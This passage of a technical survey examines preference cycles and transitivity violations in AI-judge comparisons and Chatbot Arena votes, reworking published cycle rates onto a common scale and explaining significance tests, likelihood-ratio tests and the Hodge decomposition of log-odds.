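#### Position bias and the cycles that remain

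To separate out the effect of answer order, Xu and colleagues call a prompt consistent if all three of the judge's preferences stay on the same side of 0.5 when the answers swap places. In the closest-matched triple, GPT-4-Turbo was consistent on 217 of the 805 prompts and broke transitivity on one of those 217 (0.5%). On the other 588 prompts, it broke transitivity 67 times (11%) with ties counted and 22 times (4%) without them.

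The team infers that position bias is an important cause but not the only one. They attribute the rest to the judge's hidden criteria, which they suppose can work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are of similar quality. For this triple, the evidence for this explanation is a single prompt out of 217. Some other instructions to the judge produced more cases. GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity on 10 of 181 consistent prompts when it wrote out its reasoning, had a checklist of quality questions and could declare a tie.

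Written reasoning generally made the judge's preferences less transitive. It raised the number of consistent prompts from 217 to 301, so the judge depended less on position. But the number of prompts on which the judge broke transitivity rose from 68 to 153 with near-ties counted, and from 23 to 47 without them. When the judge could also declare ties, the count without near-ties rose to 92. A checklist without written reasoning changed almost nothing, giving 64 violations with near-ties and 23 without.

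How researchers handle answer order also affects the number of violations. Xu and colleagues compared averaging over both orders with using a single random order for each comparison. Averaging lowered GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, depending on the triple. It raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's slightly, because it turned confident position-based choices into ties.

#### From prompts to models

Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts and found no cycles among the 1,140 triples that the 20 models form. When they repeated the analysis with one call per comparison and the answers in random order, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. This cycle probably comes from the noisier method, since it disappears with four calls per comparison.

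Rankings can change with the baseline even when there are no cycles. The team used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same place in all 20, and on average two rankings gave 61% of the models the same place. Under strong stochastic transitivity, changing the opponent could not reverse the order of two models. The measured win rates therefore violate that condition, though a difference of one percentage point is enough to swap two neighbours in a ranking, and some of the swaps may be sampling error.

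Their example of a departure from the score-difference rule is also small. As judge, GPT-4-Turbo split evenly between its own answers and GPT-4o's, and preferred GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. The rule therefore predicts that it would prefer its own answers to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, and it did so 72% of the time.

Xu and colleagues propose comparing every pair of models, rather than each model with the fixed baseline, and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%.

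### Rates per triple and rates per document

Even when few triples of answers form a cycle, a large share of prompts can have at least one. Gupta and Kumar (2026) report this as their main finding in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. They used eight systems' summaries of each of 30 news articles from SummEval, a public collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Four models judged every pair of summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with three queries per pair. The prompt allowed only A or B as an answer, so no query could end in a tie.

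On coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular, depending on the judge, but 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar argue that the low average rate hides widespread unreliability on individual documents, and they recommend always reporting the share of documents with a cycle as well.

Much of the contrast arises because eight summaries make 56 triples, and a document counts as affected if any of them is circular. If triples were independent and 1% of them were circular, the chance that a document had none would be 0.99^56, or 57%, so 43% of documents would have at least one. The table applies the same calculation to each judge's rate of circular triples on coherence.

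| Judge | Circular triples | Documents with a cycle, expected if triples were independent | Documents with a cycle, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.2% | 71% | 50% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 90% | 50% |

In all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, fewer documents contain a cycle than the rate per triple would predict if triples were independent. The number of documents with a cycle is therefore not evidence of a problem beyond the rate per triple, and it depends as much on the number of summaries as on the judge. If Gupta and Kumar had used all 16 of SummEval's systems, each document would have 560 triples, and a rate of 1% per triple would produce a cycle in over 99% of documents under the same assumption.

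The observed shares fall short because cycles cluster. Some clustering is unavoidable, since triples share pairs. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently but reverses its verdict on the best and the worst, that one reversal creates six cycles. Reversing the verdict on two neighbours in the ranking creates none. A judge that makes occasional random errors would therefore also concentrate its cycles in a few documents.

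Mistral Small is a more extreme case. On its worst document, 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%) were circular, when the maximum is 20 and a coin-flipping judge would average 14. That document accounts for about a quarter of all the cycles this judge produced on coherence. Counting cycles per document helps find such cases, since the average over documents would not show that the judge was in effect guessing on one of them.

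Gupta and Kumar also conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge. That may be true of their other measure, which concerns numerical ratings, but their cycle counts vary more between judges than between criteria. Averaged over the judges, the share of circular triples is 2.9% for fluency and between 2.1% and 2.2% for the other three criteria. Averaged over the criteria, it ranges from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral Small. They also state that the median document has no cycles, but this cannot be right for every case, because Llama produced at least one cycle on two thirds of the documents when it judged fluency.

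#### Sets of five answers

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) draws sets of five answers and checks each set for cycles. Among ten judges that answered directly on SummEval coherence, the share of sets with a cycle ranged from 3.8% for Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, to 17.5% for GPT-3.5. A judge that flipped coins would produce a cycle in 88% of sets, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible outcomes of a set's ten comparisons form a ranking.

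Five answers make ten triples, of which at most five can be circular if each pair has one verdict. The share of circular triples is therefore between a tenth and a half of the share of sets with at least one circular triple. That is between 1.75% and 8.75% for GPT-3.5, and between 0.4% and 1.9% for Phi-3-medium.

As in the AlpacaEval experiments, written reasoning increased circularity. All ten judges had cycles in more sets when they reasoned first, and the share of sets without cycles fell to between 42.6% and 82.3%. Liu, Guo and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads judges to apply a somewhat different standard in each comparison. Reasoning first also increased circularity for all ten judges on a task with more objective answers, ordering events by time or cause.

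Position bias can hide cycles as well as create them, depending on the order of the answers. Mistral-7B had no cycle in 95.1% of sets when judging coherence, one of the best results, but it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 59.9% of pairs. A judge that always picked the answer shown first would look perfectly transitive if researchers always put A before B, B before C and A before C. The same judge would produce cycles 25% of the time if they randomized the order within each pair.

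### Chains, samples and circular components

Jahan and colleagues, whose dataset of long answers came up earlier, tested three AI judges on triples of answers to the same question. They queried each judge three times for each verdict, at temperature zero, and took the majority. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%.

The rates Jahan and colleagues report depend on which triples they counted. They describe some triples as not testable, such as one in which answer B beats both A and C, so the verdict on A and C cannot complete a cycle. If they left such triples out of the denominator, their rates are shares of chains, in which A beat B and B beat C, and a judge choosing at random would turn 50% of chains into cycles. A rate of c among chains equals a rate of c / (3 − 2c) among all triples. The three figures would then be 1.6%, 4.4% and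 5.7% of all triples, much closer to the rates on SummEval.

The differences between the three judges remain large on either reading, with one judge choosing in a circle three times as often as another. Yet all three predicted human choices almost equally well, with accuracies of 69.4%, 68.4% and 68.3% on a sample of the dataset, in the same order as above. Judges with higher cycle rates were also more sensitive to answer order. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4o's accuracy by half a percentage point and lowered the accuracy of the other two by 1.7 and 2.0 points.

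*Pairwise or Pointwise?* gives rates for two Llama 3 judges on UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt. The 8B model was intransitive in 10.8% of samples and the 70B model in 7.6%. When the models judged only how well the answers followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%. The paper also names HelpSteer2 as a source for this test but gives no figures for it. HelpSteer2 has only two answers per prompt, and a circle needs at least three, so the test would require added answers.

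The share of triples that are circular again depends on what the overall figures are percentages of. The test looks for cases in which A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C, which suggests percentages of all chains in which A beat B and B beat C. If so, the overall figures correspond to 3.9% and 2.7% of triples. If they are instead percentages of prompts with four answers each, and the violations are all cycles, the 10.8% would mean that between 2.7% and 5.4% of triples are circular, because at most two of a prompt's four triples can be.

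*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger figures, including a non-transitivity of 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. For each AlpacaEval prompt, the researchers had the judge compare every pair of answers from seven models and drew an arrow from the loser to the winner. The 67.96% is the share of answers that belong to a group of three or more in which one can follow the arrows from any answer to any other. It is an average over AlpacaEval's five subsets, where the share ranged from 63.68% to 75.36%.

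A single verdict can put all the answers to a prompt in a group. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first, five of the 35 triples (14%) are circular, but all seven answers are in the group and the prompt scores 100%. With no ties, a judge that chose by coin flip would score 96% on average, so 68%, though high, is well below chance.

Ties raise the figure further. Yu and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded disagreeing verdicts as a tie, with arrows in both directions. They exclude a group only if every pair in it is tied. Suppose the judge ranks the seven answers consistently, except that it ties the first with the last. The tie adds an arrow from the first answer back to the last, which closes a loop through all seven. The prompt again scores 100%, although it contains no cycle in the ordinary sense. The share of ordinary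 cycles therefore can't be calculated from the 67.96%.

The measure still allows comparisons between judges on the same prompts. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 81.5%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.3%, and Auto-J, a 13B model built for judging, scored 56.6%. When the team offered Qwen2.5-Max a tie as a third option, its average rose to 76.6%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts lowered the smaller model's score to 64.3%, or to 50.5% when the team first removed the verdicts that completed circles.

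### The figures side by side

Most of these rates are much closer together than the published numbers when they are expressed as a share of triples and include only true cycles. They run from 0.25% to 2.9% for the two GPT judges on AlpacaEval and from 0.8% to 4.1% for the judges on SummEval. If the rates for long answers and for UltraFeedback are per chain, they correspond to between 1.6% and 5.7%. All of these are far below the 25% expected from coin flips. A judge with no circular preferences could also produce rates in this range by chance. For example, a Bradley–Terry judge that prefers A to B and B to C 85% of the time each produces a cycle in 4.4% of cases when it judges each pair once.

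Repeating each comparison can make such a judge less likely to choose in a circle. If it prefers A to B and B to C 90% of the time each, a majority vote over three independent verdicts on each pair lowers the chance of a cycle from 2% to 0.1%. If both preferences are 60%, the chance falls only from 22% to 19%, so a few repeats do little for close answers. Repeats also do little at temperature zero, where the judge mostly gives the same verdict each time.

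Every judge in the table dates from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for the models developers use as judges in late 2026. Newer judges in the table did not always produce fewer cycles, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had more than three times the rate of the older GPT-4o on the same task. The last column gives the figure a judge would get by flipping a coin for each pair or, in the row where near-ties count, by choosing at random among win, loss and tie.

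| Source and judges | Published figure | Share of what | Ties | Repeats and answer order | Random judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% and 20.9–22.9% | prompts, one triple each | near-ties count and cause most violations | two calls in each order, averaged | 52% |
| Xu and colleagues, same judges, no tie band | 0.25–2.9% and 0.25–2.0% | prompts, one triple each | none | two calls in each order, averaged | 25% |
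| Gupta and Kumar, four judges, coherence | 0.8–4.1% | triples | not allowed | three calls, no order swap described | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar, four judges, coherence | 33–50% | documents with any cycle among 56 triples | not allowed | three calls, no order swap described | almost 100% |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues, ten judges, coherence, direct answers | 3.8–17.5% | sets of five answers with any cycle | not allowed | order effects measured separately | 88% |
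| Jahan and colleagues, three judges | 4.7–15.3% | probably chains | not allowed | three calls, majority; order effects measured separately | 50% if chains |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, two Llama 3 judges | 7.6–10.8% | samples, probably chains | a tie between A and C would count | order varied | 50% if chains |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Max | 67.96% | answers in a circular group, seven per prompt | disagreement between orders is a tie, and ties can close a circle | one call in each order | 96% without ties |

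## Majority cycles and tests of weak stochastic transitivity

Whether three models form a majority cycle depends on their true choice probabilities, but researchers only see vote shares. A model that wins 52% of a few hundred votes could easily have a true win probability of 48%. Reversing any one majority in a cycle turns it into a ranking, so the evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest majority.

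### How many votes a cycle needs

The usual check on one majority is a one-sided significance test. The researcher assumes that the true probability is one half, and calculates how often chance alone would give a share at least as high as the observed one. The majority is significant at the 5% level if the answer is 5% or less. When the true probability is one half, the share among n votes varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and a significant share lies at least 1.645 standard deviations above one half. An observed share s therefore passes if

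n ≥ (0.8225 / (s − 0.5))².

For a share of 55%, this gives about 270 votes. That is often too few, because the observed share will fall below 55% about half the time when the true probability is exactly 55%. With 270 votes per pair, all three majorities of a real 55% cycle would pass the test only about one time in eight. The last column of the table gives the votes per pair needed to raise this chance to 80%.

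| Size of all three majorities | Votes per pair for an observed share of this size to pass | Votes per pair for an 80% chance that all three pass |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 6,800 | 24,200 |
| 52% | 1,700 | 6,000 |
| 55% | 270 | 960 |
| 60% | 68 | 240 |
| 66.7% | 25 | 80 |

A researcher who chose the triple in advance can test each pair at the ordinary 5% threshold. If there is no real cycle, at least one of the three majorities in the apparent cycle is false, and a false majority passes its test at most 5% of the time.

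Observed cycles that have not passed such a test are common. If no pair ends in a tie, the vote shares of three equally good models form a cycle 25% of the time, however many votes they receive. Suppose instead that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and the score-difference rule holds, so that A beats C 60% of the time. The shares then form a cycle about 10% of the time with 51 votes on each pair, and less than 1% of the time with 201.

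### Tests that assume transitivity

Most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis. Toyoda (2026) lists several in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. Shafir tested the choices of honey bees, and Waite those of gray jays, one pair at a time with binomial tests like the one above. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne proposed a likelihood-ratio test that covers all the pairs together.

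A likelihood-ratio test compares how well two sets of choice probabilities fit the same votes. The first set is the observed vote shares, which make the recorded votes most likely. The second set makes the votes most likely among all sets that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the first likelihood to the second. It is zero if the observed shares are already transitive, and it grows as the second set fits worse.

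With three models, the calculation is short. If the observed shares form a cycle, the cheapest way to remove it is to set one pair's probability to exactly one half, choosing the pair whose votes give the least evidence against a tie. If that pair has n votes and a majority share s, the statistic is

2n × [s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2(1 − s))].

For a share of 55%, the likelihood-ratio statistic grows by about 0.01 per vote. The critical value for a triple at the 5% level is 2.71, so the test again needs about 270 votes on the weakest pair. For one triple, the likelihood-ratio test and three separate binomial tests therefore give nearly the same result. With more models, several pairs can be at the boundary of a violation at once, so the critical value has to be higher.

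The test is very conservative when several probabilities are near one half. The 5% error rate applies when one pair is tied and the other two are so lopsided that they always produce significant majorities in the same direction around the cycle. If two pairs are tied, both must produce a significant majority in that direction by chance, which happens 0.25% of the time. If all three are tied, the rate is 0.025%. The test therefore seldom reports a false cycle among evenly matched models, but it is also unlikely to detect a real cycle with small majorities.

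Toyoda points out that failing to reject transitivity is not evidence that it holds. A table with only ten votes per pair would almost always pass the test.

### Tests that assume a violation

Toyoda reverses the hypotheses to get positive evidence for transitivity. The null is that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere in the table, and rejecting it requires ruling out a violation in every triple.

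A triple can form a cycle in two directions. For each direction, the test finds the pairs whose observed majorities contradict that cycle and adds up the evidence against a tie in those pairs, using the formula above. The smaller of the two sums measures how close the triple is to being circular, with smaller values meaning closer. The test statistic is the smallest of these values over all triples in the table, and the test classifies the table as transitive at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 4.23.

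Suppose that each pair gets 100 votes, and that A beats B in 60% of them, B beats C in 60% and A beats C in 70%. Only the last result conflicts with the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it adds 16.5 to the evidence against that cycle. The two 60% results conflict with the opposite cycle and add 4.0 each to the evidence against it. The test statistic is the smaller total, 8.1, which is above the threshold, so the test classifies the triple as transitive. With the same shares and 50 votes per pair, the statistic would be 4.03, just below the threshold. If all three shares were 55%, it would take about 420 votes per pair to reach the threshold.

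The threshold is higher than 2.71 because the worst case is different. Suppose that C always beats A, while A ties exactly with B, and B with C. This triple violates weak stochastic transitivity, because A does at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, yet A always loses to C. The vote shares will still be transitive three times in four, since they form a cycle only if A happens to come out ahead of B and B ahead of C. With enough votes, a threshold of 4.23 holds the error rate at 5% when two pairs are tied like this.

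An earlier procedure by Haddenhorst and colleagues (2021) can fail when pairs are exactly tied. It tests comparisons as they arrive, combining binomial tests on the separate pairs. Its error guarantee holds only if every true probability differs from one half by more than a margin the user chooses. Toyoda simulated the procedure with a margin of four percentage points. When two pairs were exactly tied, it wrongly declared the table transitive far more than 5% of the time, and more votes made this worse, probably because they gave the count on a tied pair more opportunities to cross a decision threshold by chance. When all the probabilities were 0.6 or 0.4 and a real cycle existed, neither test made an error in 2,000 simulations.

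The older procedure has an advantage when its assumption holds. Toyoda simulated transitive tables of 3, 10 and 15 items, in which the better item in every pair won by the same margin. At a win rate of 55%, the sequential procedure generally confirmed transitivity more often. At 65%, the likelihood-ratio test reached high power with fewer votes, especially with 15 items.

Toyoda's test needs the same number of votes on every pair, which chatbot leaderboards do not have. Many triples will also have too few votes for the tests to establish either a cycle or a ranking.

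### Searching many triples

Searching a leaderboard of 20 models for cycles involves 1,140 triples. If all 20 models were equally good, about 285 triples would show a cycle in the vote shares, but only 0.3 on average would show one with three significant majorities. False cycles are more likely in triples with two large majorities and one near-tie, where up to 5% of tests can find a cycle that doesn't exist. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of triples. With 1,140 triples, an observed majority of 55% would then need about 1,540 votes to be significant, instead of 270.

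Toyoda's test needs no such correction. If the table contains a violation, the test makes an error only when every triple, including the violating one, looks clearly transitive, and adding triples can only make that less likely. Toyoda proves that the largest possible error rate is the same for three items as for any larger number. The test loses power, however, because one close triple is enough to prevent it from confirming transitivity.

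Another way to avoid searching for individual triples is to summarize the whole table in one number. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for strong stochastic transitivity by computing a deficit that grows as the table departs from the condition. The researchers simulate 1,000 tables in which the null hypothesis is true, with the same number of comparisons on each pair as the real table, and count how many have a deficit at least as large as the real one. Because the deficit is calculated the same way for every table, the test accounts for the number of triples. The same method would work for weak stochastic transitivity.

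Some tests for cycles define them differently. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, call a triple cyclical if its average margins from A to B, B to C and C back to A do not sum to zero. On the log-odds scale, this means that the score-difference rule fails, which can happen without any majority cycle.

### Cycles in Arena votes

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, propose a method for finding the best model cheaply. The method requires a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other more than half the time. To check that this is realistic, they examined seven tables of human preferences, covering text, search, images and video. All seven had a Condorcet winner, but four violated weak stochastic transitivity. This is possible because the best model can beat every other while models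 below it form a cycle.

Only one of those four tables consists of text answers from chatbots, and it comes from 2023 votes on Chatbot Arena. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B, and ChatGLM-6B beat GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, but RWKV did not beat GPT4All. This triple violates the moderate and strong conditions as well as the weak one. Gharat and colleagues give RWKV, Alpaca-13B and Dolly-v2-12B as another triple that breaks the strong condition.

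These examples come without vote counts or a significance test. Gharat and colleagues included a model in the table only if every pair had at least one comparison, and they set no higher minimum. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) describes 33,000 conversations with 20 models, collected from more than 13,000 users between April and June 2023. After removing duplicates, *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) counts 32,980 comparisons, including ties, or an average of about 174 for each of the 190 pairs. LMSYS's post shows the number for each pair only in an image, but the votes are public, so anyone could count them for this triple.

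If the three pairs had the average number of votes and no ties, each majority would need to reach 56% to pass. Ties raise this threshold because they leave fewer decisive votes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that 20.4% of votes were ties in a much larger set from Arena. At that rate, each pair would have about 138 decisive votes, and each majority would need to reach 57%.

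The ratings from the same period suggest that at least one of the three majorities arose by chance. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gave GPT4All 986 points, RWKV 950 and ChatGLM 905. These Elo ratings predict that GPT4All beats ChatGLM 61% of the time, but in the cycle ChatGLM won the majority. The other two majorities agree with the ratings. If the ratings were right, ChatGLM would win a majority by chance about 5% of the time with 51 decisive votes and 14% of the time with 21. The table has 190 pairs, so there are many opportunities for such a reversal.

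For the cycle to be statistically significant, ChatGLM would need to win about 57% of the votes against a model that the ratings favored, assuming the pair had an average number of votes. That could happen if the two models had different strengths on the prompts that users sent, but a small sample is the simpler explanation for the cycle. Votes from the same user may also be less independent than the tests assume, which would raise the required percentage.

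Gharat and colleagues report another cycle among eight anonymized image generators. Model B beat D with 52%, D beat C with 52%, and C beat B with 51%. To pass a one-sided 5% test against an even split, the first two majorities would each need about 1,700 votes and the third about 6,800. Because the published share is rounded, the third could need anywhere from 3,000 to 27,000. Models B, C, D and E are all within two percentage points of an even split against one another. If these four models were equally good, each of their four triples would have a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle, so chance alone would produce one cycle on average. The table has one clear cycle among them.

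A third cycle appears on the vision leaderboard, where models answer questions about images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gharat and colleagues again give no vote counts, so this cycle is also unconfirmed.

Larger releases of Arena votes do not necessarily help confirm majorities, because the number of model pairs grows faster than the number of models. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports 1,374,996 comparisons over 3,455 pairs of models up to September 2024. That averages 398 per pair, or about 317 without ties, which is enough to confirm an observed majority of 55% but not one of 52%. *Arena 140K*, a later release from Stanford AIMS Lab, has 128,287 comparisons of 53 models. If they were spread evenly over all possible pairs, each pair would have 93, and a majority would need to reach 58.5% to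 be confirmed, even before removing ties.

MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, has a more balanced design. LMSYS collected 3,300 expert judgments on answers from six models. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* takes a majority vote wherever several people judged the same pair of answers, which leaves 2,396 of the 2,400 possible combinations of question part and model pair. Each pair of models therefore has about 160 results, close to the equal numbers that Toyoda's test requires. Because the comparisons cover nearly every pair of answers, they could also show cycles among human verdicts on specific answers, which most corpora cannot. However, the models range from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and cycles are less likely among models that differ so much in quality.

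### Cycles in AI-judge profiles

*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026), a paper about combining circular preferences into one ranking, reports the highest published rate of majority cycles for AI judges. A majority cycle appeared in 1,249 of 3,600 profiles, or 34.7%. Each profile is a table of one AI judge's comparisons of seven similar systems on only five questions.

They built the profiles from existing scores that ten AI judges had given 63 systems' answers on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts. They ranked the systems on 100 questions and divided the ranking into nine groups of seven adjacent systems. They then split 200 other questions into 40 blocks of five. Each combination of block, judge and group is one profile, for a total of 3,600 (40 × 10 × 9).

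In each profile, every pair of systems is compared on five questions. On each question, the system whose answer has the higher score gets a win, and a tie gives each system half a win. With five independent results, only 5–0 is significant at the 5% level, because a given system would get 4–1 or better by chance 19% of the time.

No cycle in these profiles could pass such a test. The judge scores each answer separately, so its results for three answers on a single question cannot form a cycle, and at most two of the three can agree with any given cycle. Over five questions, at most ten of the fifteen results can agree with that cycle, so its weakest majority is 3–2 at best. A majority at least that large in a given direction would occur by chance half the time.

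Random variation between questions can also produce more cycles than Liu, Chen and Yan found. If a judge ranked the seven answers at random on every question, 6.9% of triples would be circular. Each profile would contain 2.4 circular triples on average, and by a rough estimate two thirds of profiles would contain at least one. Differences in quality between real systems lower the rate, but the researchers kept these differences small by grouping similar systems together. Across the nine groups, they found cycles in 22% to 41% of profiles.

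Most of the cycles also disappeared when the researchers smoothed the profiles, replacing each table of log-odds with its closest approximation of a simpler kind, which can still contain cycles. Only 103 of the 1,249 circular profiles kept one. This is what one would expect if many of the original cycles came from having only five questions, though it is not a significance test.

The 3,600 profiles are not independent evidence, because they all draw on the same 200 questions. Pooling the 40 blocks would give 90 tables, one for each judge and group, with 200 results for every pair. An observed majority of 56% would then be significant, so the same scores could provide a much better test. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over 805 prompts and found no model-level cycle.

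## Strong stochastic transitivity and the score-difference rule in human votes

Votes can break strong stochastic transitivity and the score-difference rule even when every majority agrees with a single ranking. The score-difference rule is easier to test than the absence of majority cycles. A majority cycle depends only on whether three win rates are above one half. The rule predicts an exact win rate for every pair, so researchers can add up small departures from it over a whole table of votes. Three papers have tested the rule on Arena votes, and the votes broke it each time.

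### Log-odds around a loop

The rule can be checked by adding up the log-odds that each item beats the next around a loop of items in which each neighbouring pair has votes. Some set of scores reproduces the log-odds exactly if and only if this total is zero for every loop. Xing (2026) proves both directions in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. If such scores exist, each one enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, one item can be given a score of zero, and every other item the sum of the log-odds along a chain of compared pairs leading from it to the first item. Every chain then gives the same score, and any two neighbours' scores differ by exactly their log-odds.

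In the earlier example, P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both 0.6 and P(A over C) is 0.55. The log-odds around the loop sum to 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.201, or about 0.61, rather than zero, so no set of scores can produce all three probabilities.

If every pair of models has votes, checking triples is enough to test the score-difference rule, because any longer loop divides into triangles. But leaderboards lack votes for many pairs, and four models can break the rule around a loop even if no three of them have votes on all three pairs.

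The Hodge decomposition measures how far the votes depart from the rule. It splits the log-odds into a circular remainder and the differences between the best-fitting scores, which minimize the squared errors weighted by the number of votes on each pair. When all three pairs in a triple have the same number of votes, the remainder on each pair is a third of the total around the loop. In the example, the scores give log-odds of 0.202, 0.202 and 0.404, which each differ from the observed values by the remainder of 0.203. When some pairs have no votes, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* divides the remainder into circulation around triples and a "harmonic" part that runs only around longer loops.

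Xing measures the remainder as a share of the total squared log-odds. That share is 100% in the Condorcet example, where all three answers get the same score. It is 34% in the example above, which has no majority cycle, so a large circular share does not imply one.

The remainder can still distort a ranking. Xing shows that when the log-odds are small, Bradley–Terry scores are close to the scores in the Hodge split, which ignore the remainder. In Xing's example with moderate log-odds, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. Every majority supports the order A, B, C, but with equal votes Bradley–Terry puts B first, because B's total share of wins is 1.28 and A's is 1.20. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe the general case, in which A beats B and C at the same rate. B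 overtakes A whenever P(B over C) is greater than 3 × P(A over B) − 1. Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out, because it requires A to beat C at least as often as B does.

### Testing for a circular part in Arena votes

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) applied a likelihood-ratio test to Arena votes on 129 models. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry model that should improve the fit only by chance if the model is correct. An improvement as large as the one they found would occur by chance about one time in 1,000. The result does not show which pairs break the rule or why. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses fixed scores, it could also fail the test if the language models' strength or voters' tastes changed over time.

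Xing measured the circular part itself, starting from 57,477 Arena comparisons among 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the comparisons), kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and used the largest group of models that these pairs connect. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, so the test covers only 15% of the 496 possible pairs among those models.

Sampling error alone produces some circular remainder. To estimate how much, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, used them to simulate 2,000 sets of votes with the same number on each pair, and calculated the circular share of each set. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% were below 3.5%. The real votes had a share of 4.2%, which gives a p-value of 0.008. A likelihood-ratio statistic checked against simulations gave a p-value of 0.007. Xing therefore rejects, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that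 any single score per model produced the votes.

Strictly, the test rejects the combination of single scores and the Bradley–Terry curve. With a different curve, single scores could produce probabilities that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but still leave a circular remainder in the log-odds.

The score-difference rule misfits human votes only slightly. With the best-fitting scores, it loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for sampling error. For evenly matched models, the corrected loss is equivalent to a typical error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate.

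The result depends partly on how Xing treats ties and pairs with few votes. The p-value is 0.046 with a minimum of 50 votes per pair and 0.008 with a minimum of 200. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raises the p-value to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the result is no longer significant if the analysis also includes pairs with few decisive votes. The largest departure in any single triple is about three standard errors, which is unremarkable among so many triples, so the evidence comes from the total across triples.

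Xing cautions that the votes pool many prompts and voters, and pooling can break the rule even if it holds for every prompt, as in the earlier example of two kinds of prompt. Xing also notes that the analysis covers only the pairs that the platform chose to show often.

#### Limited attention as an explanation

Xing proposes that voters notice some differences between answers more easily than others. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

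η + β × (R_A − R_B),

where R is the value that a voter would give an answer after careful thought, β is the attention that the pair receives, and η is a leaning towards one answer for other reasons, such as its position or format. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the log-odds follow the rule, because attention only stretches or shrinks all the gaps equally. If β varies between pairs, the sum around a loop is generally not zero. Values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C produce the misranking described above if voters pay ten times as much attention to B against C as to A against C.

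Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 50–50 vote is a sign that two answers are equally good, but on Xing's account one may be much better in a way that voters did not notice, for example because the other contains a subtle factual error.

Arena votes can't show whether this explanation is right. Xing proves that for any values R, some combination of β and η reproduces the same choice probabilities, so more votes of the same kind would not separate value from attention. The evidence for varying attention comes from a different task, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Some participants were six times as sensitive as others to the same difference. Participants also took longer when the bars were equally close, averaging 2.2 seconds against 1.4 seconds for the largest difference, so response times gave information about the size of the difference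 that single choices did not. Xing notes that the task measures perception, not preference. It also shows that sensitivity varies between people, not that it varies between pairs. However, pooling the choices of people with different sensitivities generally breaks the score-difference rule too, even if everyone judges the same pairs.

#### Why multipliers cannot create a majority cycle

Varying attention cannot produce a majority cycle by itself. Suppose η is zero and the log-odds of A over B are k × (s_A − s_B), where the positive multiplier k can differ for every pair. Because k is positive, A has the majority exactly when s_A is greater than s_B. The majorities therefore follow the order of the scores, and weak stochastic transitivity holds however much k varies.

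The leaning η has no such limit. If it differs from pair to pair, it can reverse individual majorities and create a cycle.

### More decisive votes between related models

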